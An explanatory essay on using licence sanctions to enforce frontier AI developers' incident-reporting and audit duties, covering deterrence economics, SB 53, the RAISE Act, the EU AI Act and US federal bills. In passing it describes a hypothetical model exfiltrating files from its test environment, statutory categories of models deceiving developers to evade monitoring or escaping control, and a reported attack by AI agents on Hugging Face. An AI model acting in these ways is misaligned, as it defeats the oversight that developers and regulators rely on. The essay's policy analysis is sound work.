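# Licence suspension and revocation as sanctions for AI safety reporting and audit duties

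## Licences, sanctions and the condition for compliance

A licence is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Governments use licences to control who may drive a car, run a bank, sell a vaccine or operate a nuclear reactor. The authority that grants a licence can usually also limit, suspend or permanently withdraw it, and relies on that threat to make licence holders follow the rules.

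Since 2023 legislators, researchers and the heads of some AI companies have proposed licences of this kind for frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models above a computing threshold that a given law sets. Several proposals attach a reporting duty and an audit duty to the licence. The developer must tell an authority about safety incidents or risk assessments, and must have an independent party check its compliance and report the result. A developer that hid an incident or misled its auditor would then risk losing its permission to operate. How far that risk would change its conduct depends on what it would lose, whether anyone would notice the breach, and whether the regulator would impose a penalty that also hurts the developer's customers.

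### Licences and their neighbours

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes licensing as a system in which officials review and deliberate before they permit an activity. Registration is closer to a formality that lets the government monitor an activity and respond when something goes wrong. A dog owner registers a dog with the town by filling in a form, whereas a company that wants to sell a vaccine in the United States must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and clinical studies and a draft label, wait through a long review, and sometimes receive inspectors at its plant.

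| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence | Official permission without which an activity is unlawful, and which the authority can limit, suspend or withdraw | A driving licence |
| Registration | An entry in an official record that tells the authority who is doing what | A town's register of dogs |
| Certification | A recognised body's statement that a person or product meets a standard; the activity is lawful without it | The organic label on a box of eggs |
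| Licence condition | A limit or duty that comes with a licence | "Must wear glasses" on a driving licence |
| Suspension | Temporary withdrawal of a licence, usually until the holder meets stated conditions | A restaurant that must stay shut until its kitchen passes a new inspection |
| Revocation | Permanent withdrawal of a licence | A doctor whom the medical board strikes off |

Official names don't reliably show which of these a government is running. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but it first weighs the costs and benefits of each one. Aircraft makers need a "type certificate" before they can sell a new design. Both work as licences, because selling without them is unlawful. The effect of losing a licence also depends on whether it covers a company or a single product. A drug maker that loses approval for one drug can still sell its others, whereas a bank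 that loses its licence can no longer operate as a bank.

Governments can also shut a firm or a person out of a market that has no licensing system. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which the US Securities and Exchange Commission can bar people from serving as directors of public companies, even though directors don't need a licence. A government order that takes a product off a market without revoking a licence is a market-access suspension. Governments have issued such orders against AI services, including one against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in June 2026.

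### How a licence sanction differs from a fine

Unlike a fine, a suspension stops the activity. A restaurant closed for a dirty kitchen cannot make customers ill while it is shut, even if its owner is rich enough to ignore any fine. The same would apply to an AI service that a regulator had reason to think dangerous. A licence sanction can therefore be worth imposing even on a firm that no penalty would have deterred.

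This protective effect has limits for AI. Some developers publish their models in full, so anyone can download and modify them, and suspending the developer's licence does not remove those copies. A developer might also keep using a model internally while its public service is suspended, unless the licence covers internal use.

Withdrawing a licence can also cost a firm more than a fine. A fine cannot take more than the firm can pay, and statutes usually cap it well below that. Withdrawal takes away future earnings, so a young company with little cash and large expected profits could lose far more than it could ever pay as a fine. But withdrawal also harms customers and workers who did nothing wrong, and the firm knows that this gives the regulator a reason to hold back.

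### What reporting and audit duties ask of a developer

Most regulators of dangerous industries rely on information from the firms they oversee. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that AI developers might have to report accidents above a certain severity, and that the regulator might need powers to demand documents, inspect sites and require audits against established safety and risk-management frameworks. Smith (2024) goes further in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, proposing that a model's capabilities be tested at regular intervals during training, again before release, and continuously afterwards, and that users' inputs and the model's outputs be monitored, so that the developer can identify and report new dangers as they appear.

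Reporting and audit duties are hard to enforce because the firm holds the information that would prove a breach. Suppose a model under test copies files out of the closed environment in which its developer runs it. The only evidence is in logs on the developer's own servers and the memories of a few employees. If the developer does not report the incident, the regulator sees no sign that it happened. When a factory discharges solvent into a river, people downstream can take samples, but outsiders often have no way to detect an incident inside an AI laboratory.

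An audit only partly closes the gap, because the auditor relies on the models, records and staff that the developer makes available, and a developer under pressure has some freedom in choosing them. The regulator may also lack people who can tell a good safety test from a bad one. Smith notes that machine learning expertise is mostly in industry and universities and is scarce in the federal government.

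Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) is more hopeful. It argues that incident reporting and third-party audits, with government oversight, would let the state learn about risks and verify companies' claims without a drastic increase in capacity. Guha and colleagues add some evidence that hedge funds misreported less after registration became compulsory. They also suggest borrowing from medical research, where scientists register a clinical trial before they run it. If developers had to register their safety tests in advance, with the data and measures they meant to use, they would find it harder to drop a test quietly when the result was bad. The hedge-fund finding is encouraging, but it probably makes the prospects for AI look better than they are, because a fund's returns leave traces with its investors and brokers.

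### The compliance condition

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). He treated the offender as someone who compares the gain from an offence with the punishment, weighted by the chance of suffering it. Becker used a single probability that ran all the way from the offence to the conviction. For licence sanctions it helps to split that probability in two, because a regulator may know perfectly well about a breach and still decide not to close the firm down. The calculation then needs four quantities:

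- G, the gain from breach: what the firm saves or earns by not complying.
- D, the detection probability: the chance that the breach comes to the regulator's knowledge.
- S, the follow-through probability: the chance that the regulator imposes the sanction once it knows.
- L, the loss from the sanction: the value the firm loses if the regulator imposes it.

A firm that breaches collects G, and with probability D × S it loses L. Its expected profit from the breach is therefore G − (D × S × L). A firm that weighs only money complies when this number is negative, that is, when

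D × S × L > G.

Suppose a developer would save 50 million dollars by skipping an audit and launching its model on time. Its licence is worth 3 billion dollars. The regulator has an even chance of finding out (D = 0.5), and the developer believes that a regulator who finds out would revoke the licence one time in fifty (S = 0.02). The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.02 × 3 billion, or 30 million dollars. This is less than the 50 million saved, so the developer skips the audit, even though the penalty is sixty times the gain.

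With the other numbers held fixed, the firm would comply if its licence were worth more than 5 billion dollars, if the detection probability were above 83 per cent, or if the follow-through probability were above about 3.3 per cent. The last is the smallest step by far. The detection probability can at most double from 0.5, while the follow-through probability starts so low that it could rise fiftyfold. The figures are invented, but the pattern should be common wherever a regulator has one enormous penalty that it hardly ever uses.

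A modest fine can be more effective than the enormous penalty. Suppose the same regulator could impose a fine of 120 million dollars, one twenty-fifth of that penalty, and did so in nine out of ten of the cases it knew about. The expected loss would be 0.5 × 0.9 × 120 million, or 54 million dollars, and the developer would comply.

A very heavy sanction may make the regulator less willing to impose it, in which case S falls as L rises. The threat is credible only if the regulator would still choose to carry it out after the breach, when deterrence has already failed and the collateral harm lies ahead. This limits a conclusion often drawn from Becker's model, that it is economical to catch few offenders and punish them heavily because detection is expensive and raising a statutory penalty is cheap. That conclusion holds only if the size of the penalty does not affect the probabilities.

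The calculation also depends on what the firm believes. If no developer has ever lost a licence, a firm may estimate S as close to zero, whatever the regulator privately intends. And the condition assumes that the firm cares only about its average outcome. Managers who dread ruin would comply at a lower expected loss than the formula requires, while those competing for a very large prize might risk a violation even if they would lose on average.

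The condition leaves out several things that keep firms honest, including reputation. Customers and investors may leave once they hear of a breach, without waiting for the regulator to impose a sanction. In the worked example, losing a little over 40 million dollars of business whenever the regulator learned of a breach and made it public would be enough to make the developer comply. This is the reasoning behind publishing offenders' names along with the penalties, a practice Anderljung and colleagues describe in financial regulation.

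A company is made up of people whose interests differ from its own. An executive who would keep a bonus if a breach went unnoticed, but face a personal ban or prosecution if it came out, weighs the risk differently from the shareholders. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham tried to use this difference in a bill they introduced in July 2023. Guha and colleagues report that it would have required the top executives of dominant technology platforms to certify each year, under a licence to operate, that their company had complied with a long list of duties.

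Some engineers and managers also report incidents out of a sense of duty, either because they think it right or because the law requires it. Smith observed at the start of 2024 that many frontier developers had begun to set up evaluation frameworks under voluntary commitments. Firms run by people with this sense of duty would comply even if a breach were profitable, so for them the condition is stricter than necessary. It is still the right test for a regulator to apply, because the regulator can't tell from outside which firms those are or how long the same people will stay in charge.

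### Proposals to license AI developers

Licensing became prominent in the American debate through a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Senator John Kennedy that he would set up a new agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities. According to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, he wanted an agency that "can take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". Revocation was therefore part of the idea from early on. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* replied that licensing alone would not provide effective oversight of large language models, especially if it covered only efforts above Altman's threshold.

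Anderljung and colleagues, whose group included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, developed the idea in the same year. They presented licensing as the preventive alternative to penalties after the fact. They wrote that a government could require a licence to deploy a model, similar to the approval of a new drug, or a licence to develop one, before training. They gave two main reasons for licensing development. Thieves may steal a model before its release, and developers often use models internally or in small trials long before the public sees them. They wrote that licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities and might have been an excessive burden for the models of 2023.

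In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, which ties licences to reporting and audits more directly than other proposals do. Its first element is a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. According to Guha and colleagues, a company wanting to deploy a sophisticated general-purpose model would have had to give the body information about the model, run programmes for risk management, data governance and pre-release testing, report adverse incidents, and submit to audits by the body.

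Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a more detailed scheme modelled on aircraft certification. It covers any model whose planned training run exceeds a high computing threshold. The developer first applies for authorisation to train, giving details of the model, a timetable, estimates of how its capabilities will grow, and proof of security measures. During training, which is monitored, the regulator and developer agree on the requirements for lawful release and on an experiment to test each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. A model that passes receives a document stating the conditions of its deployment and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

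Salvador also explains why developers might be tempted to cut corners, citing a July 2024 *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to rush tests to meet a launch date. In the compliance condition, the days saved before a launch are part of G. The first implementation problem he lists is unsanctioned deployment, for instance inside the company, which a regulator would find hard to detect.

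The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued first that it cannot contain the technology, because malicious developers would train models without a licence. Finding them would require surveillance of data centres, which would have to grow more intrusive as training became cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019 the cost of training an image classifier to a given performance fell by a factor of 44. Training Falcon, one of the most capable open-source language models when they wrote, took two months on 384 graphics processors, at an estimated cost of less than a million dollars. A licence requirement for only the largest models would therefore contain the technology for a few years at most.

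Their second argument is that if only a handful of companies are allowed to build the best models, those companies gain power over prices, what users can say and read, and AI policy. Thousands of applications would also depend on the same few models and share their security flaws.

The first argument is stronger against licensing as a way to stop dangerous models from spreading than against licence sanctions as a way to make known companies report. The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability keeps falling, but the cost of training the most advanced models has risen. *Certified Safe* puts the largest training investment at $600,000 in 2017 and more than $100 million in 2024. The firms at the frontier are therefore few and easy to identify, and they have large businesses to lose. Licence sanctions can put pressure on them even if another group secretly trains a model as capable as last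 year's. This reply does not answer the argument about concentration. Concentration also weakens the sanction, because the fewer suppliers the market has, the more customers suffer when the regulator suspends one.

Guha and colleagues share both worries and add practical ones. Safety standards work best when they match how people use a product, as crash tests imitate real collisions, but a general-purpose model has no single use to match. The 950 medical devices with AI that the FDA had approved by August 2024 are narrow tools. Developers also update their models often, so an agency would have to decide which updates need a new licence. It would also need enough skilled staff to revoke licences as well as grant them. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) likewise found in *An FDA for AI?* that simply copying drug-style approval would suit frontier AI badly, partly because the regulated product is hard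 to define and partly because nobody can put reliable probabilities on the dangers.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the US constitutional protection of free speech may cover some algorithms or their outputs but does not rule out a licensing system. It finds that procedural due process imposes a firmer requirement, under which the government would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. This matters especially for revocation, because the state must generally give notice and a hearing before it takes such an interest away, and a firm with good lawyers can prolong the hearing. Congress enacted neither the Warren-Graham bill nor the Blumenthal-Hawley framework.

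## AI reporting and audit duties and the penalties behind them

While the licensing proposals stalled in Congress, the European Union and several American states passed laws that require frontier developers to report safety incidents. These laws kept the reporting duties from the licensing debate but mostly omitted the licence. A developer that hides an incident risks a modest fine in California, but in Europe it risks a much larger fine and, at least in principle, an order to withdraw its model from the market.

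### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the act in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

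Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the Act lets the state fine only the large ones, those above the revenue threshold. A start-up that trains a frontier model with investors' money and has little revenue therefore breaks the law if it hides an incident, but faces no civil penalty under the Act.

A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority such as the police. The Act counts four kinds of event:

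- someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model and death or injury results;
- the model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

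"Catastrophic" here means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than a billion dollars of property damage. The model must also have caused the harm in one of a few listed ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

The Act sets high thresholds for reporting. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) credits the attack with prompting several bills. If a similar attack injured nobody and did less than a billion dollars of damage, the wording of the Act would require the developer to report it only if its agents had also deceived the developer and materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The narrowness was partly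 deliberate. An analysis for the California Assembly lists amendments that restricted some categories to incidents that actually result in harm. The same round of amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Large developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework", a written account of how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Every three months, they must send the Office a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. These duties do not require an audit, since a developer that involved no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so.

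The framework is binding once published. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, points out that the state can fine a developer for breaking its own commitments. This lets the law cover some matters that legislators would struggle to specify. But the developer writes the framework, and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company with cautious lawyers will probably promise as little as the Act allows.

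Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, through a civil action, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. The Act gives nobody the power to suspend a model. L in the compliance condition is therefore at most $1 million per violation, so even if detection and punishment were certain, the fine would outweigh only a smaller gain. One hidden incident could produce several violations, such as a missing report followed by a false public statement, but the total would still be small for any company with the $500 million in revenue required for a fine to apply. If SB 53 changes conduct, it most likely does so through publicity, staff's sense of legal obligation, and the prospect of stricter law later.

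### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) was originally quite different from SB 53, but the final version is close to it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original version covered only models that had also cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and that California's wording replaced much of the text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

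The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) uses the same thresholds and the same four kinds of incident as California, but allows 72 hours for a report instead of 15 days. It also changes when the period starts, which is probably a bigger improvement than the shorter deadline. California's period runs from the discovery of a critical safety incident, so a developer could spend weeks deciding whether an event qualifies and claim that it had not yet discovered one. New York's period also starts when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If engineers saw those facts in a log on Monday, the period would start on Monday, even if the company's lawyers were still debating on Friday whether the event qualified.

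Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. According to the law firm Davis Polk, that office will enforce some of the duties and the Attorney General will enforce others. Published summaries give different maximum fines. BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, gives $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, whereas Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives $1 million per violation. Both sets of maximums are of the same order as California's.

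New York has one requirement that resembles licensing. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the department before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement must include the company's identity and contact details, as well as information about its owners if the company is privately or closely held. The developer also pays a share of the department's costs.

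A developer must therefore file the statement to operate lawfully. But nothing in this description lets the department refuse or cancel the statement, and the developer supplies no evidence that its models are safe, so the statement is a registration. A later legislature could build on it, since the department will already have a list of who is operating and fee income to pay for staff.

Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment review of California's first year under SB 53, lists Illinois and New York among the states inspired by that law.

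### The European Union

Kodama and Chen explain that the EU's AI Act binds every company that has used at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, to train a model deployed in the EU. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can grant a waiver. Article 55 of the Act requires these companies to test their models, reduce systemic risks (in essence, large-scale risks from the most capable models), protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

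The reporting deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show how they comply with the Act. The Act itself sets no number of days. A signatory must report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment within fifteen. It must report again at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. An incident can be much smaller here than in California, since a single death qualifies, as does a theft of model weights that harms nobody.

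OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's chapter on safety and security, but Meta declined. A developer that does not sign must still meet every obligation in Article 55 and convince the Commission that it complies by other means. Kodama and Chen quote guidelines under which such a developer may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will understand less of what the developer is doing. Closer inspection is a mild but sensible incentive to sign, and the regulator can impose it easily.

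The Code also comes closer than the state laws to an audit duty. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test each new frontier model unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and the Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release. These evaluators examine the model, but nobody has to check and certify that the company followed its own procedures or reported all its incidents.

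| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Who must report incidents | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | As in California | Developers that train a model with at least 10²⁵ operations and deploy it in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver |
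| What they must report | Deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception by a model | As in California | Serious disruption of infrastructure, cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
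| Independent audit | No | No | Outside evaluation of new models, but no audit of compliance |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations (BillTrack50); $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster) | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
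| Power to stop a model | No | None in the transparency and reporting rules | Yes, under Article 93 |

### How the Commission could take a model off the market

Articles 90 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act set out a route from suspicion to sanction.

1. The AI Office learns of a possible problem from an incident report, for example, or from an alert by the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It can then demand documents and information from the developer.
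2. If the documents don't settle whether the developer complies, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code.
3. The Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.
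4. Where it considers this necessary and appropriate, the Commission can request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk about which an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. If the developer does not comply with the request, the Commission can fine it, after sending its preliminary findings and giving it a chance to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

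Restricting a model limits how the developer can offer it, for instance only to certain customers. Withdrawing it stops further supply. Recalling it also reaches copies or services that customers already have.

Article 93 is a power to suspend market access rather than revoke a licence, since the developer never needed permission to enter the market. It is weaker than revocation, which makes every further sale unlawful. The Act uses the word "request", and the fine in Article 101 backs that request. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion would face a fine of up to €600 million for refusing, which is a serious sum but one it could choose to pay.

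The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall does not clearly prevent the Commission from using this power against a developer that only failed to report, because its sole condition is that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". But EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate, and it is hard to imagine the Commission withdrawing a widely used model over a late report when it could fine the company instead. Withdrawal is more plausible if the missing report concerned a danger that is still present, because it would then also protect the public. For an ordinary breach of Article 55, developers have reason to expect a fine rather than withdrawal.

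### The federal position in the United States

The federal government has no comparable statute. An executive order of June 2026 rules out mandatory licensing of AI models, and the White House Accord, which the president and six technology companies signed that September, is voluntary. Congress could still pass a licensing law, since an executive order only directs federal agencies, but President Trump's attitude makes that unlikely during his term. When several heads of AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, he answered that strong regulation would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN.

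The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would apply nationally and fix several weaknesses in SB 53. As in New York, a developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one had occurred. Loss of control and unauthorised access to model weights would both count as incidents, whether or not anyone was hurt. Developers would find it much harder to avoid reporting an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

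The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Every frontier developer would have to report incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would also need an annual independent audit of its compliance with its own framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of such spending, would have to let an outside organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce continuously assess whether its safeguards were adequate. Measuring spending as well as revenue covers well-funded companies that sell little, although they must still meet the revenue threshold.

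Its fines also work differently from California's. The maximum is again $1 million per violation, but each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The developer in the previous section's worked example would save $50 million by skipping an audit. Suppose the authorities have an even chance of detecting the breach and impose the maximum fine in 90% of the cases they detect. The developer would still skip the audit if it faced a single $1 million fine. With daily fines, the expected penalty exceeds the saving after 112 days (0.5 × 0.9 × $112 million = $50.4 million). A court could set a lower figure, but counting each day separately makes the fine a substantial deterrent without raising the $1 million maximum.

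The FRONTIER Act also requires a disclosure statement much like New York's, and this too is a registration. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has filed a current statement and paid a fee, and the specific penalty for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives the Commerce Department no power to reject or cancel it on safety grounds. A court could order a developer that never filed to stop operating, but only until it filed.

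### A federal power to suspend

The FRONTIER Act's main power to stop a model is a separate emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use on finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, through one of the listed kinds of misuse or malfunction. An order could cover the whole model, or only certain users, purposes or channels. It would extend to modified versions, and to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs.

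The procedure has two stages, a provisional order and then a final order. The Secretary would normally give the developer notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order. If the danger was too imminent for that, the Secretary could act at once and explain why in writing. The developer would have ten days to ask for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. If the developer applied the day after receiving the order, it would have an answer by day 31, and the order would lapse by day 38 unless a final order had replaced it. No provisional order could last longer than 45 days, and the Secretary could not issue a second one on the same facts. A final order would run for 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding.

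A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order would stay in force during the challenge unless the court decided otherwise. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison. These penalties are heavy enough to matter to any firm, and they fall on individuals as well as shareholders.

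All this, however, depends on danger rather than disobedience. A developer that concealed ten incidents, none of which pointed to an imminent catastrophe, would face only fines. The bill links the reporting and audit duties to suspension only indirectly. A hidden incident might later become part of the evidence for an emergency order, and an outside assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. This link may even discourage developers from reporting, because the Secretary might base a suspension on a candid report of a serious incident.

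The bill would also make the emergency order the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. No other federal official, including the president, could impose such a restriction, and a developer could sue over any attempt. The drafters evidently wanted the power to exist but worried about its misuse.

In autumn 2026 Anthropic shared its own draft AI bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would let the Commerce Department halt a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, and would strip all other federal agencies of any power to suspend one. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi thought Anthropic was more afraid of enforcement against itself than of weak enforcement against everyone. The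 same post quotes a more sympathetic reader, Charlie Bullock, who agreed that the shutdown power was weaker than in the FRONTIER Act but thought there might be a reason for it, because a president who disliked a particular AI company would find that power the easiest to abuse.

Both points have some force. A judge protects a developer from a political vendetta but probably makes a lawful suspension slower and less certain, which lowers S. Anthropic is not a neutral drafter, since it would be among the first companies the law covered.

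The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. According to WLRN, it would require developers of advanced systems to maintain methods for suspending them or shutting them down, which could include cutting off users. A government order to stop a system is more effective if the developer has already built a way to carry it out.

### Bills that would check models before release

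Two Senate bills come closer to a true licence because they would act before a model reaches the market.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who published the 2023 licensing framework, later introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a compulsory Department of Energy testing programme for any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to supply code, training data, model weights and architecture details on request. The bill sets steep daily fines and makes deployment conditional on compliance, which according to the article means taking part in the programme. It is less clear that a poor result would keep a model off the market.

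S. 2938 is therefore an incomplete safety licence, but it is interesting for information duties because a developer that refused to hand over its data would lose the right to deploy. Under the FRONTIER Act, only danger leads to a loss of market access. S. 2938 would also have the department draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight, so its sponsors seem to have meant the programme as a first step.

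Mitt Romney and four Senate colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) on 19 December 2024. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to review models before deployment for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It covered models above 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or designed for work in those fields. To address the shortage of expertise that critics of licensing point to, it would have let the office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules and borrow staff from other agencies. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks after its introduction.

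### The bills after the November 2026 elections

In September 2026, Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined AI bill ready for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities in both houses of the next Congress, which weakened the case for a quick compromise.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, summarise a *Politico* report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

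The July text would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose new substantive duties on AI developers in risk disclosure, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The most consequential change in the reworked version is that it would set a federal minimum, overriding only state laws that are less strict. States could then keep experimenting with tougher penalties, conceivably involving licences.

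Also in November, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released the outline of another AI bill. Releasing an outline does not commit anyone to particular powers or penalties.

### The record of penalties

New York cannot yet have punished anyone under the RAISE Act, because the law is not in force until January 2027.

California has had the power to seek fines since January 2026. The summary of the review by Singer and colleagues, published that November, mentions no penalty and describes the state as still making its first decisions about how to run the law, such as how to sort incident information. Outsiders have little information because the Act exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. A fine would be easier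 to see than a report because the Attorney General has to seek it in court.

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026. To fine a developer by December, it would have had to gather evidence, send the developer preliminary findings and hear its reply within about four months. The Commission's competition cases, which follow a broadly similar pattern, usually take years. It is therefore unlikely to have already completed a case over an unreported incident, and even less likely to have ordered a developer to withdraw a model.

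Developers therefore have almost no cases from which to estimate the follow-through probability. They may reasonably estimate it as low for now, but a single early case, even one ending in a small fine, could change that estimate substantially.

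## What a firm loses when a licence is suspended or withdrawn

When a regulator withdraws a licence, the loss L in the compliance condition is mostly future profit. A taxi driver who earns $10,000 a year more than he could in any other job loses $10,000 for each year without his licence. If he could earn just as much driving a delivery van, losing the licence would cost him almost nothing, and the threat of losing it would have little effect on how he drives.

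### Future profit as a bond

Economists first worked out this idea for reputations. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked why a firm would keep a promise that no court enforces. In their model, customers cannot judge a product's quality until they have bought it, but anyone who receives poor quality immediately tells all the others. A firm can therefore cheat for only one period. After that, customers will buy from it only goods of the lowest quality, which they can recognise before buying and which earn the firm no profit.

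Suppose an honest firm earns a profit of H every year, a cheating firm earns C once, and the interest rate is r. An endless series of honest profits is worth H/r today, and the cheating profit, which arrives at the end of the first year, is worth C/(1 + r). The firm stays honest when

H/r > C/(1 + r), or equivalently C/H < (1 + r)/r.

At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the firm stays honest unless a year of cheating would earn more than 21 times the profit from a year of honest trading. But if competition has pushed the price down to cost, honest trading earns no profit (H is zero) and the firm always cheats. Customers who want good quality must therefore pay somewhat more than it costs to produce. The extra profit works like a bond that the firm forfeits if it cheats.

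The bond shrinks when the firm cares less about later years. If r rises to 50 per cent, the right-hand side falls from 21 to 3. AI developers may well discount the future this steeply, because a model can be out of date within a year and some of their managers expect the next few years to decide who leads the industry.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, reached a similar result and added that the higher price repays sellers for the cost of building their reputations. A firm can therefore have a lot to lose without having earned unusual profits over its life. A developer that made losses for five years while it built a model and found customers would forfeit the returns on that spending if it lost its licence in the sixth.

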